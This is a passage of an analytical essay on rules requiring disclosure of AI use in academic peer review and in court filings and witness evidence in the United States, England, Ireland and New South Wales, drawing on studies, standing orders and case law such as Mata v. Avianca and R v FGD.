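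The estimate for ICLR's 2026 conference is much higher. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, though when the company tested it on human-written ICLR reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues found a more serious problem. When they had an AI model expand the main points of a human review, Pangram usually labelled the result as fully AI-generated. The 21% may therefore include many reviews by people who formed their own opinion and had a chatbot write it up.

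ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use, but it did not punish anyone based only on a detector's result. Its organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs took these flags into account when reporting poor reviews. I think this is a sound use of an imperfect tool, because a wrong flag gives an area chair some extra reading but doesn't get the reviewer's own paper rejected.

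### Verdicts that leave no trace

Like He and Bu's word counts, both methods miss a reviewer who takes her verdict from a chatbot and writes it up in her own words. They are more likely to flag a colleague who spends two days on the same paper, reaches her own verdict, and then has a chatbot correct her English.

The survey suggests this is a real problem. Among reviewers under Policy B, 36.5% admitted using AI in at least one way the policy prohibited. About 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Another 41% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the policy allowed. One respondent acknowledged that they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Others may have been influenced without noticing,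 as readers were in *First Impressions*.

### Do AI-assisted reviews change decisions?

Several studies have found that AI-assisted reviews are more generous. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared similar papers at ICLR 2024 and found that having one AI-assisted review raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 for borderline papers. At ICLR 2026, fully AI-generated reviews averaged 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the wording. The difference may also arise because reviewers who rely on AI are less engaged, or more lenient to begin with.

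Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs and found that AI-assisted reviewers scored the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than other reviewers did, but scored good papers about the same. Area chairs who used AI to help with their own summaries were also more likely to accept a paper with the same scores, by an amount equivalent to raising a 50% chance of acceptance to about 55%. AI may not be the cause, since area chairs chose whether to use it. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write these summaries alone, it accepted far fewer papers than the area chairs had, so the area chairs were evidently not just copying its verdicts.

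ICML ran the only randomised test of the rules themselves. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors allowed Policy B and moved a random tenth of them to Policy A. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. This is reassuring about the policy, but it doesn't show that AI verdicts are harmless, because Policy B allowed only the kinds of help least likely to change a score, and many reviewers ignored the limits of both policies. Going by Pangram's results, the choice of policy changed whether a review looked human-written in only about 13% of cases. Sharma and colleagues found that AI raised scores by roughly a quarter of a point on average. If each of those reviews became that much more generous, the overall average would rise by about 0.03 points, which the experiment could easily have missed.

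Newer models also make it harder to predict whether an undeclared AI verdict would favour acceptance or rejection. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had several current models score the same 150 papers. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them worth accepting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 7%. An area chair who learned that a reviewer had relied on a chatbot's opinion would therefore also want to know which chatbot. Every model also gave lower scores on average when a paper stated that AI had done all the work, so a reviewer who borrows a chatbot's verdict may unknowingly penalise an author for being honest about using AI.

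### Labelled reviews and logged conversations

Two conferences have tried using AI openly in peer review. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence attached a labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, visible to the people deciding on them. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred these reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought them more likely to make technical errors. A label lets an area chair discount the AI's opinion, or at least avoid mistaking it for a human expert's, but it can't stop the human reviewers from consulting a chatbot as well.

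The NeurIPS conference has designed an experiment that would reveal more. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a chatbot built into the reviewing site, or with a more structured version of that chatbot. The site logs every prompt and answer alongside the final review. This log could show that a reviewer asked for a verdict and then adopted it, even if she rewrote every word. The organisers replace all names with random codes and don't tell area chairs which reviews had AI help, so researchers can use the log but the person deciding on the paper can't. The log would also miss any other chatbot a reviewer opened in a different window.

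## United States courts: certificates that name the tool and mark the passages

American judges began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in 2023, after a brief filed in New York relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. They did so even though anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Some orders require only a sentence saying that the filer used AI, while others require the filer to identify the passages the AI wrote. Most of the orders respond to false citations, so they address error more than undue influence.

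### Mata v. Avianca and the first orders

The New York brief opposed a motion to dismiss Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) recounts that the judge found six cases that appeared to be "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research. Chatbots of that period produced text that fitted the pattern of legal writing but could not distinguish real cases from plausible inventions. When Grossman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, it cited a Texas decision about medical malpractice.

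The Mata ruling lists the harms of fabricated citations in a passage that a Texas magistrate judge quoted in *Laud Essandoh v. Capital One Bank NA* (2026). The opposing party spends time and money exposing the fabrications, and the court loses time too. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported, and judges are named as authors of opinions they never wrote.

Three days after the *New York Times* reported the case, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first order. It required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional databases. Three more judges issued orders within nine days. *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* (Baylson, 2023) required filers to disclose any AI "used in any way" in preparing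 a document. Judge Gabriel Fuentes required them to name the tool and explain how they used it. Judge Stephen Vaden required them to name the program, identify the specific portions of text drafted with its help, and certify that using it had not exposed confidential business information.

According to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges had issued a total of 23 such orders by February 2024. Courts are still issuing them. *Standing Order MC-11* (2026), issued in July by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, requires a "Certificate of Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage" with any pleading drafted with the help of AI.

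### What Rule 11 already required

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every pleading and motion. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. It also certifies that the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that the filing has no improper purpose, such as delay. Rule 26(g) requires a similar certification for discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Courts can sanction people who break either rule.

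Under Rule 11, a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has failed in her duty, whether the citation came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or her own memory. The court can punish her because she signed the filing, but her signature doesn't show whether anyone used AI to prepare it.

### How much the orders reveal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), which took effect across the district in September 2024, requires a brief prepared using generative AI to say so on its first page, under a separate heading. The party must identify which parts used AI only if the judge directs it to. This sensibly limits detail, since most judges will not want a marked-up copy of every brief. But the notice doesn't name the tool or the task, so the judge has little information for deciding when to ask for more.

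A May 2025 policy from Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires filers to identify up front which portions AI generated, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists similar orders from several other Pennsylvania judges in its tracker.

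The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California introduced General Order 210 in January 2026. Its form, *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), has a space for the name of the program but none for identifying the passages where it was used. Filers must certify that they checked the document using "reliable means outside of AI". According to the form, the order typically doesn't cover spelling checkers, paraphrasing tools or text polishers.

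The Essandoh order, from the Eastern District of Texas, requires disclosure at the level of the task. Magistrate Judge Bill Davis issued it in April 2026 after the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, admitted that AI had caused inaccuracies in his part of a joint report. Filers must identify each tool, explain how they used it and confirm the accuracy of every part that AI helped to prepare. The court will assume that a filing without a certificate involved no AI.

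The Northern District's rule treats a missing notice more strictly, because a party that files a brief without one certifies that generative AI prepared no part of it. Both approaches make clear what a missing statement means, which De Bie found ambiguous in mathematics papers. But they also make the omission misleading or false when a filer used AI and forgot to disclose it. In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), the Northern District found that a lawyer had broken the rule by using generative AI for a summary judgment response without disclosing it.

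In Miami-Dade County, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), from January, required a statement on any filing prepared with the help of generative AI. In May, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) replaced it and required disclosure only when AI was used to draft or generate content in the filing. Lawyers no longer had to disclose routine research on AI legal platforms, or edits for grammar, spelling or clarity. Neither version required filers to name the tool.

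The second version lasted less than a month. The Florida Supreme Court (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, called the local orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they created, and barred all of them starting 15 June. Instead, anyone who signs a filing in Florida now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

| Court or judge | What triggers disclosure | What the filer must supply |
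|---|---|---|
| Judge Baylson, 2023 | Any AI, used in any way | The fact of use |
| Northern District of Texas, 2024 | Generative AI used to prepare a brief | The fact of use, and the specific parts if the judge asks |
| Judge Arteaga, 2025 | AI-generated portions of a document | The tools and the portions |
| Southern California bankruptcy court, 2026 | Generative AI used to create content | The program |
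| Miami-Dade, May 2026 (no longer in force) | Generative AI used to draft content | The fact of use |
| Judge Davis, 2026 | AI assistance in preparing a document | Each tool and how the filer used it |

Three of these six require less than tool-level disclosure, unless a judge in the Northern District asks for more. Even the most demanding would miss some important uses. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot how to oppose a motion. It suggests two arguments and overlooks a stronger one. She confirms that the cases it cites are real, writes the brief herself and has the chatbot shorten it. Under Judge Arteaga's policy, she might mark the shortened sentences, but nothing would show that the chatbot had chosen the arguments. Under Judge Davis's order, her disclosure would show this if the lawyer described her use fully.

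The court has less need to know this than an editor or a benefits tribunal would. A brief is one side's argument, the other side has good reason to attack it, and the judge decides which is right. If the lawyer has relied too heavily on the chatbot, the person most likely to suffer is her client, who is not the certificate's intended reader.

One type of order comes closer to testing independent assessment. In a survey of standing orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, Michelle Yeary reports that Judge Cronan in New York requires litigants who use AI to describe in detail how they verified its legal authorities and factual assertions. A lawyer could still give a false account, but that takes more effort than signing a standard sentence, and a judge can question the lawyer about each step. BMJ suggests that authors give a similar account of their checking but doesn't require it.

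### The case against certificates

Grossman and colleagues argue that the orders duplicate duties lawyers already have. They doubt that a certificate will make a lawyer check her citations if the prospect of Rule 11 sanctions and professional discipline doesn't. Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, considers even Florida's new wording redundant. She regards false citations as a problem of competence that predates AI, and would have courts punish careless lawyers under the old rules.

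The definitions have also become harder to apply as legal software has changed. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that the research services Lexis and Westlaw have used AI for decades to rank search results. Read literally, Judge Baylson's order would cover almost every brief whose author searched either one, which would make the notice meaningless.

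Limiting the disclosure duty to generative AI helps, but lawyers then have to know which features of a product are generative. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Benjamin, a Miami-Dade judge, defended the court's first order and explained that it required no disclosure for ordinary Westlaw searches or Grammarly's basic corrections. It did require disclosure of Westlaw Precision AI if the lawyer used it to draft or significantly revise a filing, and GrammarlyGO, the generative version of the grammar checker, also counted as generative AI. A lawyer could therefore trigger the duty by clicking a different button in the same program. Where silence counts as a certification, a lawyer who doesn't realize this and discloses nothing has made a false one.

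Lawyers also have to find and comply with each judge's order or risk sanctions, and clients may pay for the time this takes. Grossman and colleagues worry that the orders will discourage the use of tools that could make litigation cheaper, particularly for people without lawyers. They prefer public warnings or, if a court wants a rule, a court-wide one adopted after public comment.

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took public comments on such a rule and then dropped it. The Texas Lawbook reported that the proposal would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had checked and approved all the text it generated. Many of the lawyers who commented thought this added nothing to their existing duties. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* of June 2024, the court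 announced that it would adopt no special rule "at this time" and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. The Northern District of Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, approved its own disclosure rule the same month.

According to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*, Judge Fuentes also withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it, because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. England has likewise chosen not to require such declarations from advocates.

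### What a certificate can add

Benjamin defends disclosure by arguing that it reinforces the duties of competence and candour and confirms that the lawyer has verified her work. This doesn't really answer the charge of duplication, since the lawyer's signature already confirms that she has done so, and there are better arguments for certificates.

Many people who file false citations are not lawyers and may never have heard of Rule 11. A certificate shows them the warning when they file. Even Grossman and colleagues see no problem with requiring people who represent themselves to disclose AI help. They compare this to existing rules that require such litigants, or lawyers who help them without appearing in court, to disclose the lawyer's help.

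Miami-Dade's orders also covered proposed orders, which a party drafts and a judge may sign as her own ruling. A judge who knows that AI wrote such a draft has a reason to read its findings more carefully, but Rule 11 does not require the party to tell her.

A certificate can also help the opposing party. Yeary calls certificates "litigation tools" that lawyers can use to probe an opponent's filing and prepare a motion for sanctions. This scrutiny is useful, but it gives a lawyer who used AI carefully a reason not to disclose that use.

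In Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition, decided in April 2026, Judge Nina Wang rejected a Colorado plaintiff's constitutional and other objections to a standing order on AI disclosure, calling them all "without merit". The order apparently required every filing to state whether its authors had used generative AI. Everyone who contributed to the drafting had to sign and certify that a human had reviewed any AI-drafted language, even if someone had edited it since. The plaintiff argued that this compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, breached his rights to due process and equal protection, and encroached on work product, the legal protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

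The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gave fuller reasons in Reason's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). Courts already require lawyers to state how many words a brief contains, when they served it on the other side and, in some cases, who paid for it. They also forbid a good deal of speech, such as personal insults to opponents. He argues that a duty to disclose AI use is no more intrusive than these rules and doesn't require anyone to express an opinion. The argument is convincing, but Hessert is weak authority for orders that demand more than the Colorado certificate did, such as orders to hand over prompts.

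### Whether false citations have fallen

Nobody appears to have published a count of false citations before and after a court introduced certificates, or a comparison of similar courts with and without them. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) reports more than 1,500 instances caught in the United States over three years, including more than 650 in roughly the first five months of 2026, and concludes that disclosure requirements are not working. The figures don't establish that, because many more people were using AI by 2026, opponents had learned to look for invented cases, and the total includes courts that required no disclosure.

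Individual cases show that a certificate rule can fail. In Allbaugh v. University of Scranton, a former lawyer representing himself filed an invented citation even though the judge's standing order required him to name the tool, identify the AI-drafted portions and certify his authorities. Ropes & Gray report that she imposed a $1,000 penalty. Warnings alone have a poor record too. The Eastern District of Texas had a warning in its local rules, but its *GO 25-07 Amending Local Rules* (2025) noted an increasing number of filings with unverified AI output. Comparing Florida's circuits could provide better evidence, because some required disclosure in early 2026 and others did not.

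Courts could instead check the citations. The National Law Review article proposes that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system can reject any citation without a matching case. It argues that an invented case could never pass this check because it would have no text. But the lawyers in Mata filed copies of opinions that ChatGPT had made up, so the system would have to compare each copy with an independent database.

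AI can do much of this checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case and 97% of mismatches between a case's name and its reference. It caught 84% of misrepresentations of real cases, but only 18% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. GPT-5 is now old, and newer models may do better. Before relying on such a check, a court would need to know how often it flags genuine citations. The California form requires filers to check by means other than AI, so an AI check doesn't count toward that requirement.

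For invented cases, a citation check is a better remedy than disclosure, though it can't reveal that a chatbot chose the arguments.

### Why courts seldom ask for prompts

A lawyer's instructions to a chatbot would reveal much more about its influence, but they can also reveal what she thinks of her case. If she has to disclose that she asked, "How do we explain the two-month gap in our client's records?", her opponent learns that the gap worries her. Grossman and colleagues ask when a duty to report AI use begins to infringe on work-product protection.

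The work-product doctrine, set out for federal civil cases in Rule 26(b)(3), protects documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to get it. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories. A prompt asking an AI tool for the weak points in a case consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, and the tool's answer often reveals what the lawyer asked.

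The doctrine also covers material that a lawyer's agents prepare for her, according to a passage reproduced in *Judges' Roundtable*, discussion papers for a 2026 event on AI in practice. That supports protecting work done with a chatbot at a lawyer's direction, whether or not software can strictly be an agent. Protection is less certain when a client consults a chatbot on his own initiative, because the exchange may contain none of his lawyer's thinking. An opponent might also argue that he gave up confidentiality by typing his thoughts into a company's system. The usual answer is that work product loses protection when an adversary obtains it or becomes much more likely to, and using a chatbot does not necessarily cause either.

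Courts can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring filers to keep a record rather than disclose it. Magistrate Judge Kang, in the Northern District of California, requires filers to name the generative tools they used for drafting and keep a record of the text those tools produced, in case the court asks for it. They must also keep all their prompts so they can show they complied with his order, including its rules on confidential material. The opposing party doesn't automatically see any of this. If a dispute arose over what a chatbot had contributed, the judge could read the prompts privately before deciding whether the other side should have them.

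## England, Northern Ireland and Ireland: declaring influence on evidence

English civil courts may soon require declarations about AI use from witnesses but not from the lawyers who argue cases, roughly the reverse of the American certificates. The proposal comes from the Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that reviews the civil courts of England and Wales. In January 2025 the council agreed to set up a working group on AI in court documents, which produced an interim report in February 2026 and a final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October.

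Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in pleadings, which set out a party's claim or defence, or in skeleton arguments, which outline the case for the judge. Witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw, heard or did, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses could let AI influence their reports, but would have to disclose that influence in enough detail for others to test the evidence. The recommendations are not binding until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules of these courts, adopts them.

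### Why lawyers' arguments are exempt

The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, proposed that a pleading or skeleton argument should need no declaration of AI use if it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. English lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court. If they cite invented cases, the court can admonish them publicly, make a costs order, start contempt proceedings or refer them to the police. Most consultation respondents agreed with the proposal, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the council's update of 30 June found a strong consensus that these professional duties were sufficient.

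This resembles the argument that American critics make against certificates, and it works well for legal argument because a judge can check whether the cited cases support an argument without knowing who thought of it. But when a witness gives evidence that the traffic light was red, the judge has a reason to believe it only because the witness saw the light. The same sentence would be worthless as evidence if a chatbot had generated it as something likely to help the claim.

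English rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. The Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, have a stricter practice direction, PD 57AC. It discourages lawyers from asking leading questions when they prepare a witness's trial statement, and requires them to sign a certificate.

### The result of AI use, not the tool

The working group wanted the witness's declaration to focus on "the result of such use, not on the use itself or the tool", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) notes that the declaration would not prevent a witness from using any particular tool.

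The interim report gives a practical reason for avoiding a rule based on use. As software companies build AI into ordinary legal products, lawyers may struggle to tell when and how they have used it. The council also feared that declarations would cause delay by raising more questions for the court to answer.

The council was more divided about naming the tool. A name might reassure the court that the lawyer had used a recognised and trusted system, but it might also suggest that the system, not the lawyer, was responsible for the content. The final report rejected a general duty on lawyers to identify their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. This seems right, because naming the tool reveals so little.

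Naming a tool is more useful when an overseer can repeat what the tool did. The interim report suggested letting parties use publicly available machine translation for foreign-language witness statements if they named the tool. The other side would have the original statement and could run it through the same software.

When lawyers use AI to search for evidence, disclosing their prompts may be more useful than naming the tool. In English litigation, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and since 2016 courts have accepted the use of software to help find them. The council expects arguments about whether lawyers must also reveal their prompts and how they tested them. With a badly worded prompt, the search could miss an important email, and the opponent would never know it existed. The council knew of no case where a court had needed to settle such a dispute, so it proposed no declaration.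 Another working group is reviewing the rules on handing over documents.

### What changed between the reports

| | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings and skeleton arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No declaration |
| Witness statements | The lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content of a trial statement | The witness of fact declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
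| Expert reports | The expert names the tools and explains every use except administrative ones | The expert declares AI influence on the substance, with enough detail for others to test it |
| Lawyers naming their tools | Left open | No general duty |
| Applying for permission to use AI | A rule on applications might help | No requirement to apply |

In February, the council defined generating content broadly enough to include using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. It exempted "administrative uses", meaning spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software, formatting and other help that generates no substantive content.

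By the summer, the council was unsure whether witness statements needed any declaration. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026), some respondents feared that AI would "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were hard to see. The working group replied that many of these worries were not new, and that cross-examination and the witness's signed statement of truth might be enough. In October it recommended a declaration, and the new wording included "influenced".

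That word makes the exemption depend more on the effect of using AI than on the task. A spelling correction is exempt under the October wording because it doesn't change the substance. Transcription is on the February list of exempt uses, but software that turned "I can't remember" into "I can remember" would change the substance.

The person making the declaration also changed, from the lawyer in February to the witness in October. The lawyer knows what the firm's software did with the interview notes but not whether the witness consulted a chatbot at home, while the witness may know nothing about the software. Asking both would cover both uses of AI, but the final report recommends no new rule for lawyers who prepare and sign a statement, unless they are themselves giving evidence of fact.

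A recent criminal case shows why the witness's word may not be enough. In R v Gibson, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and told it to write a statement about how the crimes had affected her. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the prompt, which asked for a text that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy and called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

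The sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts from the interview, so the statement did not increase the sentence. A more restrained prompt might have produced a statement that the judge trusted. A victim who signs such a statement can check that the facts are correct, but she may not know that AI selected and framed them.

### Three witnesses

Suppose a woman slips on a supermarket floor and sues the company. Three other shoppers give witness statements.

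The first witness describes what he saw to the woman's lawyer, whose software transcribes the recording. He reads the transcript, agrees that it is accurate and signs it. He can make the declaration under either version, because the words and the knowledge are his. The main danger is that he overlooks a transcription error. The Civil Justice Council observed that no general rule requires the lawyer to verify an automatic transcript, and that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep their notes or recordings. If the firm keeps the recording, anyone who doubts the transcript can compare the two.

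The second shopper writes his own statement and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. He wrote, "There was water or something by the freezers, I think it had been there a bit." The chatbot changes this to, "There was water by the freezers, which had been there for some time." The new sentence leaves out "or something" and "I think" and makes the spill sound older, though he would probably still call it a grammar correction. The supermarket's liability may depend on how long the water had been there. He can't honestly sign the declaration with this version, though he could have if the chatbot had only corrected his spelling.

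The danger is realistic, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers of political opinion seem more opinionated. PD 57AC lets a lawyer draft a statement from her notes of what the witness said, but the council's interim report suggested that using AI to improve its grammar or wording would go beyond what that direction allows.

The third shopper asks a chatbot what usually matters in cases like this. It tells her that courts consider whether there was a warning sign, how long the spill had been there and whether staff had noticed it. She then writes her statement without the chatbot and includes the sentence "There was no warning sign." Because every word is her own, her lawyer could have declared under the February wording that AI had not generated the content.

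Under the October wording, the answer depends on her memory. If she clearly remembered that there was no sign and only needed a reminder to mention it, the chatbot affected which facts she included, but not whether they were true. If she never noticed whether there was a sign, and came to believe there wasn't one because the question suggested it, that would be undue influence on the evidence itself. Like the readers in *First Impressions*, she might sincerely deny that the question had influenced her.

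A human lawyer could have influenced her in much the same way. Dolan and Hill point out that lawyers may properly suggest that a witness cover further matters if the draft leaves out a relevant issue. It would be odd to forbid a chatbot from raising the subject of warning signs when a lawyer may do so. But a lawyer preparing a trial statement under PD 57AC should not ask leading questions, while a chatbot might go on to suggest an answer.

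The Court of Appeal considered a more serious version of this problem in R v FGD, a rape case. The complainant's phone contained an AI-generated document summarising their recollections, followed by cross-examination-style questions and suggested answers. The trial judge regarded this as witness coaching, which is banned, and stopped the trial. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial.

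One of its reasons was that human coaching usually happens in private, whereas the AI's coaching "was fully recorded" and the jury could see all of it, as So (2026) reports in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*. The police had also recorded the complainant's main evidence soon after the first complaint and long before the complainant used AI, so the jury could compare the answers given in cross-examination with that earlier recording.

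The supermarket witness may have something similar, such as a message she sent a friend that evening. If the message mentions the missing sign, the chatbot did not give her the idea. If it doesn't, her conversation with the chatbot at least shows what the chatbot suggested. Together, these records would reveal far more than her declaration.

Obtaining such records can be unpleasant for the witness. In FGD, investigators found the documents by examining the complainant's phone, a search So describes as "broad and intrusive". The Court of Appeal warned that using AI could expose complainants in sexual cases to wider searches of their online activity, and wanted all witnesses "firmly discouraged" from using it to prepare. A civil court could limit the intrusion by asking only for conversations with AI about the evidence.

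A witness who admits the chatbot influenced her also needs a way to give evidence. The recommended declaration is a denial, so she can't make it truthfully, and rewriting her statement won't restore her original memory. Dolan and Hill suggest amending the statement of truth so that signers confirm either that the statement is their own and not produced by AI, or that they used AI to help. The House of Lords recently introduced the second kind of confirmation for written evidence to its committees. If the witness also had to describe the help, the supermarket's lawyer could ask her about it, and the judge could decide how much weight to give her evidence.

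### Complaints about the proposal

Lawyers have objected that "influenced" is unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports their concern that the term could cover even routine preparation and research. The declaration concerns only the substance of the statement, which partly answers this objection. According to Carolino, the council also wants a new practice direction to include guidance on preparing witness statements.

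That guidance could settle many of the doubtful cases. For instance, it could require witnesses to declare any facts or answers a chatbot suggested, but not a list of topics. This would be easier to apply than asking people to judge whether AI had influenced them. It would not cover a witness whose memory changed in response to a neutral question, but asking her whether AI had influenced her would probably not reveal that either.

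The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers made a different objection to the February proposal. It agreed that trial statements should be in the witness's own words, with AI doing little more than correcting grammar or spelling, but wanted guidance instead of a formal rule. It warned that declarations would lead to satellite litigation, procedural disputes that add cost and delay to the main case. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports its concern that a witness might rely on documents that AI had helped to write. An opponent who detected AI wording in the statement could then challenge it, even if the wording came from, for example, a supermarket's own accident report.

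The October wording partly resolves this. To prove the declaration false, an opponent would have to show that AI had affected the statement's substance, so traces of AI alone would not be enough. But "influenced" is broader than "generated", and lawyers could argue at length about what it covers.

FGD suggests a better answer, since the Court of Appeal thought the ordinary trial process could deal with the complainant's use of AI because the jury could see the material and assess the answers in that light. A civil judge could likewise hear questions about a chatbot while the witness is giving evidence, without a separate hearing. FGD also shows that disputes about AI can delay a case even without a declaration rule, since the trial stopped and the case went to appeal.

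### What experts would have to disclose

The interim report cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of the 525 participating experts had used AI in their role as expert witnesses. The council accepted that an expert's evidence may properly include AI-generated material if the expert identifies and explains it. Unlike a witness of fact, who can't demonstrate that her memory is accurate, an expert can set out her data and method for another expert to check.

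The council's main example of what can go wrong is Kohls v. Ellison, a federal case in Minnesota. An expert on the dangers of AI and misinformation submitted a declaration with AI-generated citations to two academic articles that did not exist. Mosby recounts in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* that the court excluded his testimony. The case shows that even an expert who knows a technology's faults can fail to catch them. Anyone could have found this error by looking up the articles, though a disclosure might have prompted someone to do so sooner.

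Undue influence on an expert would be harder to detect. Suppose an engineer has to explain why a lorry's brakes failed. She asks an AI system to extract the relevant entries from 4,000 pages of maintenance records, and it misses a failed brake test. She studies the extract and concludes that the driver was at fault. Her citations are real and her reasoning follows from the entries she read.

The interim report would have required her to name the tool and explain how she used it, although the council doubted that experts should always have to disclose using AI to extract material from long documents. The October standard suits this case better because the extract influenced her opinion. It calls for enough information "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively", as quoted by Legal Futures, without prescribing one of the four levels of detail. For the brake report,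 that should mean naming the tool, identifying the records it searched, and providing the prompt and the extract. The opposing expert could then run the search again or, better, compare the extract with the records.

The standard still relies on experts to recognise that AI has influenced them. One engineer may regard the extraction as research that influenced her opinion, while another treats it as a clerical task and does not declare it. The personal injury lawyers support disclosure by experts because lawyers need it to assess reports on subjects outside their own expertise. They also want guidance on which uses experts should declare, so that disclosure is consistent.

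In November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes her instruction as in line with the Civil Justice Council's recommendation. Smith was also deputy chair of the working group, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*.

### New South Wales, Ireland and Northern Ireland

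New South Wales has a stricter rule for witnesses. The Supreme Court's practice note, SC Gen 23, bars the use of AI to generate witness evidence. According to the Civil Justice Council, every affidavit or witness statement must declare that AI was not used to generate its content. In exceptional cases, a party may ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit. Lawyers who use AI in written submissions must confirm in the submissions that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. The English council would leave this to lawyers' existing duties.

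The Australian declaration is easier to make than the one England may adopt, because a witness is more likely to know whether AI wrote part of her statement than whether it influenced her. But because it covers only what AI wrote, the shopper who asked the chatbot what usually matters could sign it truthfully even if the chatbot had persuaded her that there was no sign.

The Irish High Court has also issued a practice direction, HC 142. Northern Ireland's Practice Direction 06/2026, signed on 23 November, takes effect on 6 January 2027 and allows a court to order a party to disclose the nature and extent of AI use. Judges in the Northern District of Texas have a similar power to ask which parts of a brief used AI, but "nature and extent" could also cover research and summaries that left no text in the document.

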